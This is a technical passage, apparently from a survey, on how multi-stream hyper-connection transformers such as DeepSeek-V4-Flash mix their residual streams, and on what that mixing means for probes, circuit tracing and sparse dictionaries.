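mHC rules out most rotations of the streams because they produce negative mixer entries. If the mixer $H$ is only required to be orthogonal, any rotation $R$ is allowed, because $RHR^{\top}$ is also orthogonal. The mixers then no longer distinguish the original streams from rotated ones. The read and write weights still do if they must be positive, as in Sengupta and colleagues' design, where they also sum to one.

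Positive read weights limit what the blocks can use. After $M$ acts on the French feature, a block that reads only the first stream receives $-\tfrac12 v$, which looks like evidence against French. A block that reads the first two streams equally receives none of the feature because the two contributions cancel, although the feature is still at full strength in the state.

The beginning and end of the network may also give the stream mean a special role. If an orthogonal model copies the embedding into every stream and adds the streams at the end, as Zhu and colleagues do, mean-preserving mixers maintain that role at every depth. A general rotation does not necessarily do so. For example, the inverse of the rotation in the table would change the embedding's weights from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 0, 0), putting the whole embedding in one stream at twice the strength.

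"The first stream" therefore has a meaning at a given sublayer, where blocks read and write, but it needn't mean the same thing ten sublayers later. A researcher can correct for this by undoing the rotations. Let $C_l$ be the composite mixer from the start of the network to sublayer $l$, and define $Y_l = C_l^{\top} X_l$. Then

$$Y_{l+1} = Y_l + C_{l+1}^{\top}\, w_l^{\top} F_l(r_l C_l Y_l).$$

In these coordinates the streams do not mix. Each contribution stays where its block wrote it, and the rotations appear only in the effective read and write weights, which can now be negative. The usual sum over blocks applies again, with four fixed stream weights for each contribution.

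As in mHC, the correction requires the mixers recorded for each token. Ignoring them can do more damage here, because a rotation in four dimensions can reverse the sign of the entire state. If the composite mixer did this for half of the French texts, a fixed linear probe that recognized one half would miss the other, even if it read the stream mean. A sparse autoencoder whose codes can't be negative, as is common, would need separate dictionary entries for $v$ and $-v$.

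Training could also assign meanings to streams directly. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams of an mHC model toward different objectives and studies how information flows between them. Training an orthogonal model this way might make some streams recognizable despite the rotations.

A literature search found no probe or sparse-dictionary experiment on a model with orthogonal mixers, and the Hugging Face page for *oHC* lists no released model. A useful experiment would be to train the same probes on $X_l$ and $Y_l$. If the probes on $Y_l$ did much better, the features would still be easy to find once the rotations were undone.

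## How strongly large trained models mix their streams

Researchers have published measurements of the mixers in two large mHC models trained by DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the 27-billion-parameter model from the paper that introduced the design. The 27-billion-parameter model's composite mixers are nearly uniform, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's individual mixers are close to the identity. These findings are mostly consistent, because small departures from the identity accumulate when the individual mixers are multiplied together.

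### Composite mixers in the 27-billion-parameter model

Xie and colleagues show a few representative mixers and composite mixers from this model as grids of numbers, each averaged over the tokens of one sequence. According to Li and colleagues, many entries in the single mixers lie between 0.05 and 0.5. All entries in the composites lie between about 0.17 and 0.35, not far from the 0.25 that complete averaging would give.

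Li and colleagues describe these composites as products over 30, 60 and 90 layers, but the model has only 30 transformer layers. Even if attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately, as Xie and colleagues do, there are 60 mixers, so no product can be longer than 60. This doesn't affect the entries, but dividing by 90 to calculate a rate of mixing from them would give the wrong result.

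Some differences between streams can survive even when mixing is "nearly uniform". If the columns of a composite sum to one and its smallest entry is 0.17, then by the contraction bound, up to $1 - 4 \times 0.17 = 0.32$ of a difference can remain. A feature that started in one stream would then have an effective stream count of at least 3.6.

The true remainder could also be zero. If all four rows of a composite were (0.35, 0.25, 0.23, 0.17), every stream would receive the same blend, yet the entries would span the whole published range. The columns would sum to 1.40, 1.00, 0.92 and 0.68, which is plausible because Xie and colleagues report composite gains of up to about 1.6. We therefore can't tell from the range alone how much of the unevenness comes from surviving differences between streams and how much from column error.

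Averaging over tokens can instead overstate mixing. If the composite mixer left the streams in place for some tokens and permuted them for others, the average could look uniform even though no token's streams had blended. The evidence from DeepSeek-V4-Flash makes this less likely, because token-to-token variation in its early mixers has little effect on prediction.

One would also expect near-uniform products by default. Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan multiplied random doubly stochastic matrices and found that the product approaches complete averaging as the number of factors grows. They count this as an advantage, because a late mixer then doesn't have to be coordinated with an early one. *cmHC*, whose models blend the streams by design, shows products that are almost indistinguishable from complete averaging when the contraction coefficient is 0.7.

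Blending that builds up with depth might also make extra layers less useful. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models of about 400 million parameters, in which the deeper models were narrower. The mHC models did best at 24 layers and showed no consistent gain from depth. Models with unconstrained hyper-connections kept improving, from a validation loss of 2.729 at 16 layers to 2.699 at 32. Blended streams might explain the difference, but the two designs differ in other ways.

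### Which streams DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads and writes

The most detailed measurements of a large model are in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, by Zhao and colleagues at Huawei. They studied the released DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model was trained on 32 trillion tokens. That is about 120 times as many as were used to train the 27-billion-parameter model.

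Zhao and colleagues ran 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from C4, a public collection of web text, through the model. They recorded the read weights, write weights and mixer for every token at each of the 86 sublayers, which they call sites. The layers are numbered 0 to 42.

The effective stream count of a block's weights measures how many streams the block uses. It averages 2.0 for reading (median 1.9) and 1.8 for writing (median 1.5). These counts use weights averaged over each sequence, which tends to raise them, so a block probably uses somewhat fewer streams for any single token. At a given site, an average of 87 percent of the tokens in a sequence have the same dominant stream for reading, and 91 percent do for writing.

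The dominant stream changes with depth. In layers 0–21, blocks read mainly from the first or second stream at 32 of the 44 sites. In layers 22–42, they read mainly from the third or fourth at 36 of the 42 sites. Neighbouring layers have the same dominant stream in 62.5 percent of cases. The model therefore differs from the small hyper-connection models in which one stream dominates throughout.

Nor does a block necessarily write where it reads. The dominant streams for reading and writing differ at 38 percent of the sites. Writing also becomes broader with depth:

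| Layers | Block | Effective count, reading | Effective count, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–21 | attention | 2.17 | 1.32 |
| 0–21 | feed-forward | 1.77 | 1.62 |
| 22–42 | attention | 2.10 | 1.84 |
| 22–42 | feed-forward | 1.95 | 2.36 |

Features that early attention blocks write therefore start out heavily concentrated in one stream, much as in the worked example, where a block wrote to only one stream. The stream depends on the site. A researcher who followed a single stream through the whole network would find it busy in one half and quieter in the other.

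### How different the streams are

Concentrated writing keeps the streams distinct. Zhao and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each pair of streams. It is 1 at the first site, where all four streams are copies of the embedding, but it falls quickly. From layer 1 onward, the average over pairs ranges from 0.24 to 0.56 across sites, with an overall mean of 0.40.

The streams move closer together around layers 10–13, separate most strongly around layers 27–29, and then converge somewhat toward the output. Average similarity also differs between pairs. It is 0.29 for the first and fourth streams and 0.56 for the second and third.

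This gives a rough idea of what a researcher loses by keeping only the stream mean. If the four streams have equal length and every pair has cosine similarity $c$, the mean accounts for a fraction

$$\frac{1 + 3c}{4}$$

of the squared length of the state. At $c = 0.40$ this is 55 percent, so the other 45 percent lies in the stream differences. Real streams differ in length, so the split is approximate, but the differences are clearly a large part of the state. In a fully blended model they would be zero.

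### Where the mixing happens

To measure mixing itself, Zhao and colleagues computed each mixer's identity deviation, the average absolute difference between its sixteen entries and those of the identity matrix. The deviation is 0 for the identity, 0.375 for complete averaging, and 0.075 for the mixer in the worked example.

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mixers' average deviation from the identity is 0.028 over all sites, 0.046 in layers 0–21 and 0.009 in layers 22–42. Attention and feed-forward sites have almost the same averages within each half. Much of the mixing happens at a few sites, with the largest exchanges at the attention blocks of layers 1, 2, 9, 11 and 22 and the feed-forward blocks of layers 0, 1 and 13. After layer 22 the mixers stay close to the identity, and 32 of the 40 sites have a deviation below 0.01.

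Any single late sublayer therefore carries each stream forward almost separately, but over many sublayers even a small exchange can add up.

### How near-identity mixers produce near-uniform composites

Zhao and colleagues define the composite mixer but do not report measurements of it, so the calculation below is a rough estimate based on their averages. It assumes that all sites in the same half of the network mix equally and that each spreads its off-diagonal weight evenly.

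Call the identity deviation $\delta$. In a doubly stochastic matrix, the amount missing from the diagonal equals the total off-diagonal weight. The sum of all sixteen absolute differences, $16\delta$, counts this weight twice, so the off-diagonal entries add up to $8\delta$. If the twelve entries are equal, each is $2\delta/3$. The mixer then has the same form as the one in the worked example, and it multiplies every stream difference by

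$$\sigma = 1 - 4 \times \frac{2\delta}{3} = 1 - \frac{8\delta}{3}.$$

For the early layers this gives $1 - 8 \times 0.046/3 = 0.877$, and for the late layers $1 - 8 \times 0.009/3 = 0.976$. Raising each factor to the number of sites gives

$$0.877^{44} \approx 0.003, \qquad 0.976^{42} \approx 0.36.$$

| | Layers 0–21 | Layers 22–42 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal entries | 0.908 | 0.982 |
| Other entries | 0.031 | 0.006 |
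| Horizon (mixers) | 8 | 42 |
| Stream difference left at the end of the range | 0.003 | 0.36 |
| Effective count at the end, for a feature that starts in one stream | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Each mixer in a network can be near the identity even when their product is close to uniform. An average early mixer keeps 91 percent of each stream in place, but 44 such mixers would remove almost all the initial differences between streams. A product of just 30 would have entries of about 0.265 on the diagonal and 0.245 elsewhere, which is even closer to uniform than the composites from the 27-billion-parameter model.

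In the late layers, by contrast, a feature that was entirely in one stream at layer 22 would still have about half of its total in that stream at the end, and over ten layers it would keep about 71 percent. If the two DeepSeek models really differ in how they mix, the difference is most likely in the second half of the network.

Real mixers depart from this estimate partly because the amount of mixing varies between sites. For a given average, unequal factors have a smaller product than equal ones. A single site that averaged the streams completely would erase every difference between them but add only 0.0085 to the average identity deviation of the early layers. The early mixing in DeepSeek-V4-Flash is concentrated in a few sites, so how long a feature stays in its stream may depend mainly on whether one of those sites comes next. For instance, a feature that a block writes shortly after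 layer 13 may stay in its stream longer than the early average suggests.

The exchange is also uneven between pairs of streams, which has the opposite effect within a single mixer. A mixer's three singular values on the stream differences add up to at least $3 - 8\delta$, so the largest is at least $1 - 8\delta/3$. Even spreading reaches this minimum, so a real mixer with the same identity deviation preserves at least one pattern of differences at least as well. If the first two streams exchanged only with each other at every site, the difference between their sum and the sum of the other two would never shrink. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, different sites exchange different pairs, so a difference that one mixer preserves may shrink at the next.

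Identity deviation also counts a permutation as mixing. A matrix that swaps two streams has a deviation of 0.25, so the formula gives a factor of one third, even though the swap preserves every difference between streams. Any early mixer that partly reorders the streams therefore shrinks differences less than the estimate implies.

Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so 0.003 is only a sign that little survives the first half. Anyone who has recorded the mixers can measure the value directly by multiplying them together for each token.

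In layers 0–21 the streams have an average cosine similarity of about 0.45, even though, by the same estimate, old differences there probably fade within a few layers. Most of the difference between the streams must therefore come from recent writes, which in that half of the network are strongly concentrated. Finding distinct streams at layer 20 would be poor evidence that a feature from layer 2 is still in the stream where it began.

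### What happens when the mixers are replaced

Measurements of the weights can't show whether the model needs them, so Zhao and colleagues changed the mixers and the read and write weights of the trained model without retraining it. They then measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next token (lower is better), on 256 sequences of C4 text. They also averaged the model's scores on six benchmarks, including general knowledge questions (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

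| Change | Perplexity | Increase | Six-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.16 | | 84.2% |
| identity mixers in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 1.9% | 84.3% |
| identity mixers in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | 41.4% | not reported |
| identity mixers in all layers | 15.88 | 42.3% | 80.9% |
| each mixer in layers 0–21 fixed to its average | 11.18 | 0.2% | 84.0% |
| only the three largest read weights | 11.42 | 2.4% | 83.8% |
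| only the three largest write weights | 11.46 | 2.7% | 84.2% |
| only the two largest read weights | 12.51 | 12.1% | 81.3% |
| only the two largest write weights | 12.72 | 14.0% | 77.6% |

The most useful result for interpretability comes from averaging the mixers. At each early site, Zhao and colleagues replaced the token-dependent mixer with its average over the 512 C4 sequences, and perplexity rose by only 0.2 percent. An analyst can therefore describe the early mixing with 44 fixed four-by-four matrices, or 704 numbers, instead of 704 numbers for every token.

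This result makes token-dependent mixers much less of a concern for a fixed linear probe. If the early mixers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash often reversed an important contrast between streams for some tokens but not others, replacing them with their averages should have done serious damage. The result also makes frozen circuit graphs more trustworthy, because the influence they miss by freezing the early mixers seems to matter little on ordinary text.

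Zhao and colleagues did not fix the read and write weights to their averages. For around one token in ten, these weights favor a different stream from the majority at that site, so a researcher still needs the weights for each token to compute path gains. An average over web text could also hide important exceptions. With averaged mixers, the GSM8K score fell from 95.8 to 94.4 percent, the largest drop among the six benchmarks, though this may be due to chance.

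Replacing the early mixers with the identity did far more harm than replacing them with their averages. The model evidently relies on the particular exchange between streams at each site. The replacement doesn't directly affect the stream mean, so the damage must begin in the differences between streams.

Early mixing may be how the model makes its early results available to blocks that read from other streams, since the dominant streams change. Suppose an early block writes "French" with weights 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a late block reads the streams with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the mixers in between blend the streams completely, the path gain is 0.55. If they are all the identity, it is 0.27, because most of the feature is still in the first stream and the late block reads mainly the third.

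The 41 percent increase measures how much this trained model depends on its early mixers, not how much mixing improves a model. It corresponds to a loss increase of 0.35, whereas adding a learned mixer lowered training loss by only 0.022 in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. A model trained without mixing can learn to write its features where later blocks read them, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not retrained after the change to its early mixers.

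Replacing the late-layer mixers with the identity raised perplexity by only 1.9 percent and left the benchmark average practically unchanged. For two nearby late sublayers, an analyst can usually ignore the mixers and compute the path gain from the write weights of the earlier one and the read weights of the later one. Over the whole second half of the network, the estimate above suggests that ignoring them would overstate how well a difference between streams survives. This doesn't seem to matter much for the model's predictions, but it might matter for measuring where a feature lies. Each recorded mixer has only sixteen entries, so there is little reason to leave them out of such a measurement.

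Zhao and colleagues did not combine averaged mixers in the early layers with identity mixers in the late ones. With that combination, none of the mixers would depend on the token, and perplexity would rise by about 2 percent if the increases from the two changes added up.

### Reading from and writing to fewer streams

Zhao and colleagues tested whether each block needs only two streams, as an effective stream count of about 2 might suggest. For each token at every site, they kept only the two or three largest weights and scaled them up to preserve the original total. They changed the read and write weights in separate experiments.

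With three weights, the model performed only slightly worse. A circuit graph could therefore leave out the weakest stream for each token at each site and still describe the model fairly well. The omitted stream would have to vary between sites, because each of the four streams is the weakest at some of them.

Keeping only two weights did much more harm, so the effective count understates how many streams matter. For example, shares of 0.68, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.08 have an effective count of 2.0, but the last two add up to 18 percent. Dropping that much at all 86 sites changes the state considerably.

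Dropping write weights hurt some tasks much more than others. GSM8K fell from 95.8 to 58.2 percent, while MMLU stayed at 85.4 percent. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, so small errors may accumulate over many tokens, whereas MMLU only requires it to rank the given multiple-choice answers.

In the GSM8K experiment, the total write weight stays the same, so a block with a given output adds exactly as much to the stream mean as before. The intervention initially changes only how that output differs across the streams, yet it ruined more than a third of the answers. The stream differences in DeepSeek-V4-Flash therefore contain or control something the model relies on to answer correctly, and a probe on the mean can miss it. The experiment doesn't identify what that is. It could be features that exist only as contrasts between streams, or simply the balance of stream strengths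 that later blocks were trained to read.

### Why the late mixers stay near the identity

Zhao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the weak mixing in late layers. The model may gain little from exchange between streams there, so training does little to increase it. Alternatively, more exchange might help, but training may barely adjust the mixer. Near the identity, changing a mixer's raw scores has only a small effect on its off-diagonal entries, so the gradient with respect to those scores is also small.

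Examining only the finished model can't distinguish these explanations. Identity mixers do little harm, which shows that the trained model makes little use of late exchange, but a model that had been able to learn more exchange might have used it. Zhao and colleagues note that distinguishing the explanations would require recording the mixers throughout training.

They suggest a similar feedback loop for the read weights. When a block reads a stream more strongly, that stream passes a larger gradient back to the components that write to it. Training can then make the stream more useful to the block, which leads the block to read it even more strongly. This might explain why blocks read mostly from about two streams, but it is also untested.

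Some developers have decided against learned mixing. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) compares the components of these designs and settles on learned read and write weights with the mixer fixed at the identity. Its reasons are competitive quality, lower overhead and no risk of instability from repeated mixing. Tencent's Hy4 preview appears to use the same arrangement. In such a model, a block's contribution would stay in the streams where the block wrote it, with the same weights, until the output.

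## Training experiments that change the amount of mixing

Zhao and colleagues changed the mixers of an already trained model. In 2026, several groups instead trained models with more or less mixing from the start. They wanted lower loss or more efficient training, so they measured loss, benchmark scores and, in one case, how similar the streams became. None of them tested whether probes, sparse dictionaries or circuit tracing still find features. Their results are mainly relevant to the question of which stream a feature is in.

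### Pulling every mixer toward the average

The closest thing to a dose experiment is *cmHC*. Its developers started from mHC-lite and blurred the 24 permutation matrices that it averages. Each 1 becomes $\lambda$ and each 0 becomes $(1-\lambda)/3$. At $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\lambda = 1/4$ every mixer would average the streams completely. In between, the blur multiplies the mixer's second singular value by

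$$\lambda' = \frac{4\lambda - 1}{3},$$

so at most $\lambda'^k$ of a stream difference remains after $k$ mixers. With $\lambda = 0.85$, a mixer that would have been the identity becomes the one in the worked example.

| $\lambda$ | Smallest possible entry | $\lambda'$ | Most that can remain after 12 mixers | Most that can remain after 48 mixers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
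| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.00002 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.002 | practically 0 |

They trained GPT-2-style models with 12, 24 and 48 sublayers (45, 120 and 360 million parameters) on two collections of web text. The streams became more alike as $\lambda$ fell, with average cosine similarities closer to 1. The differences between streams were clearly shorter at $\lambda = 0.97$ and $0.7$ than at $\lambda = 1$. Dobrushin's coefficient for the product of all the mixers limits how much of a difference can survive. Even the mildest setting, $\lambda = 0.97$, lowered this coefficient by about 0.5 compared with $\lambda = 1$, and at $\lambda = 0.7$ it was close to zero.

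This is good evidence that more mixing makes it harder to say which stream a feature is in. It doesn't show whether the feature's direction also becomes harder to find, because two streams with a cosine similarity near 1 can both contain "French" along a readable $v$. Similarity also doesn't distinguish old features that have spread across streams from new ones that the blocks wrote evenly to all of them. This would be easy to test, since the code is public and the models are small. Training the same probes on single streams and on the stream mean, at each value of $\lambda$, would show whether only the single-stream probes get worse.

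The validation losses on one of the two collections, OpenWebText, were as follows, averaged over three runs.

| Model | 12 sublayers | 24 sublayers | 48 sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| single stream | 3.564 | 3.336 | 3.244 |
| four streams, no mixing | 3.474 | 3.259 | 3.191 |
| $\lambda = 1$ (mHC-lite) | 3.476 | 3.256 | 3.195 |
| $\lambda = 0.97$ | 3.471 | 3.254 | 3.203 |
| $\lambda = 0.85$ | 3.473 | 3.258 | 3.212 |
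| $\lambda = 0.70$ | 3.476 | 3.262 | 3.217 |
| $\lambda = 0.97$ in the first two sublayers only | 3.469 | 3.254 | 3.190 |

In the shallowest model, the amount of mixing hardly affects loss. In the deepest one, loss rises steadily as $\lambda$ falls, and at $\lambda = 0.70$ the model keeps only about half of the advantage that four unmixed streams have over one. The fraction is almost the same on the other collection, FineWeb-Edu. Differences between streams fade within two or three sublayers at $\lambda = 0.70$, so roughly half of the advantage seems to depend on longer-lasting differences. The forced averaging may also have made these models harder to train, in which case longer-lasting differences would explain less of the advantage.

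### Contracting only the first sublayers

Because the effect compounds with depth, *cmHC* recommends blurring the mixers only in the first few sublayers and letting later ones stay near the identity. It argues that early mixing influences everything downstream, while late mixing affects only the last stages. It also cites evidence that later layers tend to encode more specialized features, which should be blended more carefully.

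Blurring two mixers has only a tiny direct effect. The first mixer has no effect because the streams are still identical when they reach it, and the second multiplies the differences between streams by an additional 0.96. Any large effect must come through training, and there is some sign of one. When the streams differ less, the gradients on the weights of different permutations become more alike, which keeps one permutation from dominating. In most sublayers of the 48-sublayer model, including the unblurred ones, the mixers spread their weight over more permutations than the mHC-lite mixers did. The product of all the mixers was close to uniform, although most of the later ones were near the identity.

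The gains in loss are less certain. On OpenWebText, blurring the first two mixers lowered the loss relative to mHC-lite by 0.0073 in the smallest model and 0.0024 in the middle one. With another random seed, the gains were 0.0013 and 0.0100. In the largest model, the recommended design had a loss of 3.190, about the same as the 3.191 for four streams that never mix.

The comparison with late contraction is also mostly inconclusive. In the 48-sublayer model, blurring the last one, two or ten mixers gave losses between 3.191 and 3.192. The only large effect was in the smallest model, where blurring the last ten of twelve mixers raised the loss to 3.518. But blurring all twelve gave a lower loss, 3.471, and the three runs with ten blurred mixers varied widely, so unstable training is a more likely cause than too much mixing.

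The developers also trained two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many expert networks. The 6-billion-parameter model, with $\lambda = 0.97$ in the first four sublayers, finished 0.002 below mHC and 0.005 below mHC-lite after 150 billion tokens. The 300-billion-parameter model, with $\lambda = 0.96$ in the first six sublayers, was 0.016 below mHC after 2,000 steps, very early in training for a model of that size. They didn't vary $\lambda$ at either size, so the comparison between values of $\lambda$ covers only models of up to 360 million parameters.

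### Why mixers stay near where they start

The $\lambda = 1$ models mixed little because their mixers started near the identity and stayed there. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) sets the initial raw score of the identity permutation to 0 and the scores of the other 23 permutations to −8. After the softmax, the identity has a weight of 0.992 and each of the others has 0.0003. Six permutations move a given stream to any particular other position, so the off-diagonal entries of the mixer start at about 0.002. Over 48 such mixers, a difference between streams would keep 68 percent of its strength.

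Their version of standard mHC starts even closer to the identity. It sets the off-diagonal scores themselves to −8, which makes those entries 0.0003, so 94 percent of a difference between streams would remain.

The identity isn't special in this respect. As mentioned earlier, the average mixer also stayed close to other permutations when the developers of *cmHC* started training there. The softmax suggests why. If $\alpha_m$ is the weight of permutation $m$ and $g_m$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, the gradient on the raw score is

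$$\alpha_m\Big(g_m - \sum_k \alpha_k g_k\Big).$$

For a permutation with a weight of 0.0003, the gradient is 0.0003 times a difference that may also be small. The dominant permutation gets a small gradient too, because the weighted average in the formula consists almost entirely of its own $g_m$. Training therefore gets little signal when another permutation would be better.

Li and colleagues prove an equivalent result for the Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure in standard mHC, assuming it runs to convergence. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest mixer entry at a position where the nearest permutation matrix has a zero, and let $G$ be the largest derivative of the loss with respect to any mixer entry. With four streams, no gradient on a raw score exceeds $24\,G\varepsilon$. This bound holds for any smooth loss, so the gradients shrink near any permutation, whether it is good or bad.

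Two streams make the slowdown easy to calculate. Suppose the mixer exchanges a fraction $q$ between the streams and the loss would fall if $q$ grew. For a linear loss, gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = c\,q^2(1-q)^2,$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the loss favours exchange. Going from $q = 0.1$ to 0.2 takes about 7 units of time if $c = 1$, but going from 0.001 to 0.002 takes about 500.

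The models in these experiments were not trained with plain gradient descent, though. Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a gradient a thousand times smaller can still produce a step of the same size. In simulations by Li and colleagues with four streams and no language model, the time gradient descent took to leave the identity grew roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Adam took between 1.4 and 3.3 units of time as $\varepsilon$ varied by a factor of ten thousand. Yang and Gao used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why mixers stay near the identity.

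Gradient noise might contribute, because Adam enlarges the noise along with a small gradient, and steps in opposite directions cancel. Short training could also matter. At the learning rates Yang and Gao used for their largest model, Adam could move the constant part of a raw score by only about 1.7 over the 10,000 steps, compared with an initial gap of 8. The part that depends on the input could move further. Moving away from the identity might also do little to improve the models.

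In Yang and Gao's standard mHC models, a probe on the stream mean may also be less reliable for some tokens than averages over tokens suggest. When they checked the mixers token by token, about 28 percent of the matrices to be normalized had entries so unequal that 20 rounds of normalization might not be enough. Some columns of single mixers summed to as much as 2, and for products over 24 layers the sums deviated from 1 by up to 2.2. This problem does not arise in mHC-lite.

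### What happens without a mixer

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* has the best test of whether models gain from mixing. It compares the components on a 15-billion-parameter model. In the table, "fixed" means that a block reads the plain average of the streams or writes to each of them with a weight of 1.

| Read weights | Write weights | Mixer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| single stream | | | 1.678 |
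| learned | learned | doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 |
| learned | learned | identity | 1.660 |
| learned | learned | unconstrained | 1.657 |
| fixed | learned | identity | 1.676 |
| learned | fixed | identity | 1.678 |
| fixed | fixed | doubly stochastic | 1.678 |
| fixed | fixed | unconstrained | 1.660 |

The setup nearly determines the results in two of these rows. With equal write weights and a doubly stochastic mixer, the streams stay identical, so the model is a single-stream model stored four times, and its loss matches the baseline exactly. When the streams can differ but every block reads their average, the loss improves by only 0.002. Nearly all of mHC's benefit therefore requires streams that differ and blocks that read them selectively.

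The table also helps explain why Xie and colleagues, in their early result, attributed most of the gain to the mixer. An unconstrained mixer and learned read and write weights can each do nearly everything the other can, so whichever is added first accounts for most of the gain. Once the read and write weights are learned, a doubly stochastic mixer adds 0.001.

The comparison doesn't establish that mixing is useless, because trained mHC mixers often remain near the identity and the two models may hardly differ. The experiments with forced mixing are more informative, and they produced small gains at best. However, Guo and colleagues found that orthogonal mixers beat the identity, so another kind of mixing may still help.

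At 30 billion parameters, mHC and the identity version both reached a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for a single stream. mHC averaged 62.9 on benchmarks and the identity version averaged 62.8. In a stress test on models with 230 billion parameters, at ten times the normal learning rate, mHC's gradients spiked to about 1.9 million while the identity version's stayed bounded. Tencent's Hy4 preview uses the identity design, according to *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*.

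SimpleHC, the study's own proposal, is an identity version that computes the read and write weights of four consecutive sublayers from the state before the first one. It matches the other two at 30 billion parameters. Freezing these weights for circuit tracing hides less in SimpleHC, because a feature that a sublayer writes cannot change any read or write weights until the next group of four, although later sublayers in the same group still receive it as input.

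### Gated streams in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters, also has four streams and no mixer. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen Team compared this design with others in models with 25 billion parameters. The loss was 1.617 with a single stream, 1.594 with mHC and 1.590 with the team's design. Adding a mixer brought no significant improvement.

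They also tried a much simpler version, in which each block writes to only one of the four streams, in rotation, and reads all four with constant learned weights. A block's position therefore determines which stream contains its output. This version still lowered the loss by about 0.01 compared with a single stream.

In the final design, each block writes to all four streams with one weight per stream, as in mHC, but reads with a separate weight for every entry of every stream. This keeps the stream assignment but makes a feature's direction harder to follow into a block. Suppose a stream contains "French" along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the block reads the two entries with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The block receives $(0.54, 0.08)$, which points in a different direction. A probe on the stream still finds the original direction, because reading doesn't change the stream. However, for each pair of sublayers,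 a circuit graph now needs a path gain for every entry instead of a single one.

Without a mixer, each stream is a running sum of block outputs, so the Qwen Team could split what every block reads into exact contributions from earlier blocks. One stream preserved the outputs of early attention blocks over many layers, and the other three carried mostly local information. In this case at least, knowing which stream you are looking at tells you something about what it contains. The blocks still needed to read from more than two streams. Restricting each block to the two streams it read most strongly barely raised pre-training loss at first, but the model got worse with further training.

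### Sixteen streams with sparse updates

*xHC* (2026) keeps doubly stochastic mixing but restricts it to a few streams at a time. Each sublayer reads all sixteen of the model's streams but mixes and updates only four, leaving the other twelve unchanged. In the tested configuration, two of the four are always the same, and a router chooses the other two for each token.

The developers wanted to use more streams, but in standard mHC, going from four to sixteen lowered the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model only from 2.004 to 1.998. They argue that the extra streams become redundant because a block has just one output vector, which it can only scale differently for each stream. They therefore gave feed-forward blocks three more vectors to write, each a weighted combination of the block's outputs at the current token and up to eleven earlier ones. This lowered the sixteen-stream model's loss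 to 1.984. Limiting the updates to four streams gave a loss of 1.983 and cut the extra computation from 20.1 to 3.3 percent. At 18 billion parameters, training loss was 1.799 for a single stream, 1.776 for mHC with four streams and 1.758 for xHC.

Sparse updates should slow the spread of features. If the router used the fourteen optional streams equally often, each would take part in mixing at only one sublayer in seven. But the router's choice depends on the token, so "French" might end up in the fifth stream for one word and the ninth for the next, and a probe on either stream would miss some cases. The additional vectors also make it harder to tell which component wrote a feature. In an ordinary transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, but in xHC a feed-forward block can write a feature it detected several tokens earlier into the current token's streams.

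## Sparse dictionaries trained across all streams

The training experiments compared losses, so they don't show whether researchers can still find features in a model with several streams. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) looked for features directly by training crosscoders on all four streams of a small model, and assigned most of the features to one stream. What this result means depends on where researchers train a dictionary and how they assign features to streams.

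### Five places to train a dictionary

In an ordinary transformer, an SAE at a given depth has one vector to reconstruct. With four streams, there are at least five options for what to reconstruct. The table gives the number of encoder and decoder weights each option would need in DeepSeek-V4-Flash for a dictionary with 65,536 features. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of that size on much smaller models.

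| Trained on | Numbers per token | Weights | Features it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| one stream | 4,096 | 0.54 billion | those held mainly in other streams |
| stream mean | 4,096 | 0.54 billion | contrasts between streams |
| a sublayer's input | 4,096 | 0.54 billion | those the block barely reads |
| all streams joined | 16,384 | 2.15 billion | weak ones, if the dictionary is too small |
| all streams, as a crosscoder | 16,384 | 2.15 billion | weak ones spread over several streams |

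Four single-stream dictionaries would cover the whole state, but each would relearn whatever the streams share. Poduval and colleagues found similar duplication between layers. To reduce it, they trained each later dictionary only on the part of the activation that they couldn't predict linearly from the earlier layer. In one setting, the average similarity between a dictionary direction and its closest match fell from 0.222 to 0.189. The same method might work across streams, with one dictionary for the stream mean and a second for whatever the mean doesn't predict.

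A dictionary trained on the mean of the streams takes little compute, and mixing does not affect it. But like a probe on the mean, it merges features that differ only in which stream they are in, and it ignores differences between the streams.

A dictionary can be trained on a sublayer's input, which is what the block computes with. This input includes some of the differences between streams whenever the read weights are unequal, and circuit tracing needs a dictionary there anyway. However, the next block may read from different streams, so a dictionary trained for one sublayer may describe the next one's input poorly. The dictionary can also miss features that act only by changing the read weights, write weights or mixer, since these weights and the mixer depend on all the streams.

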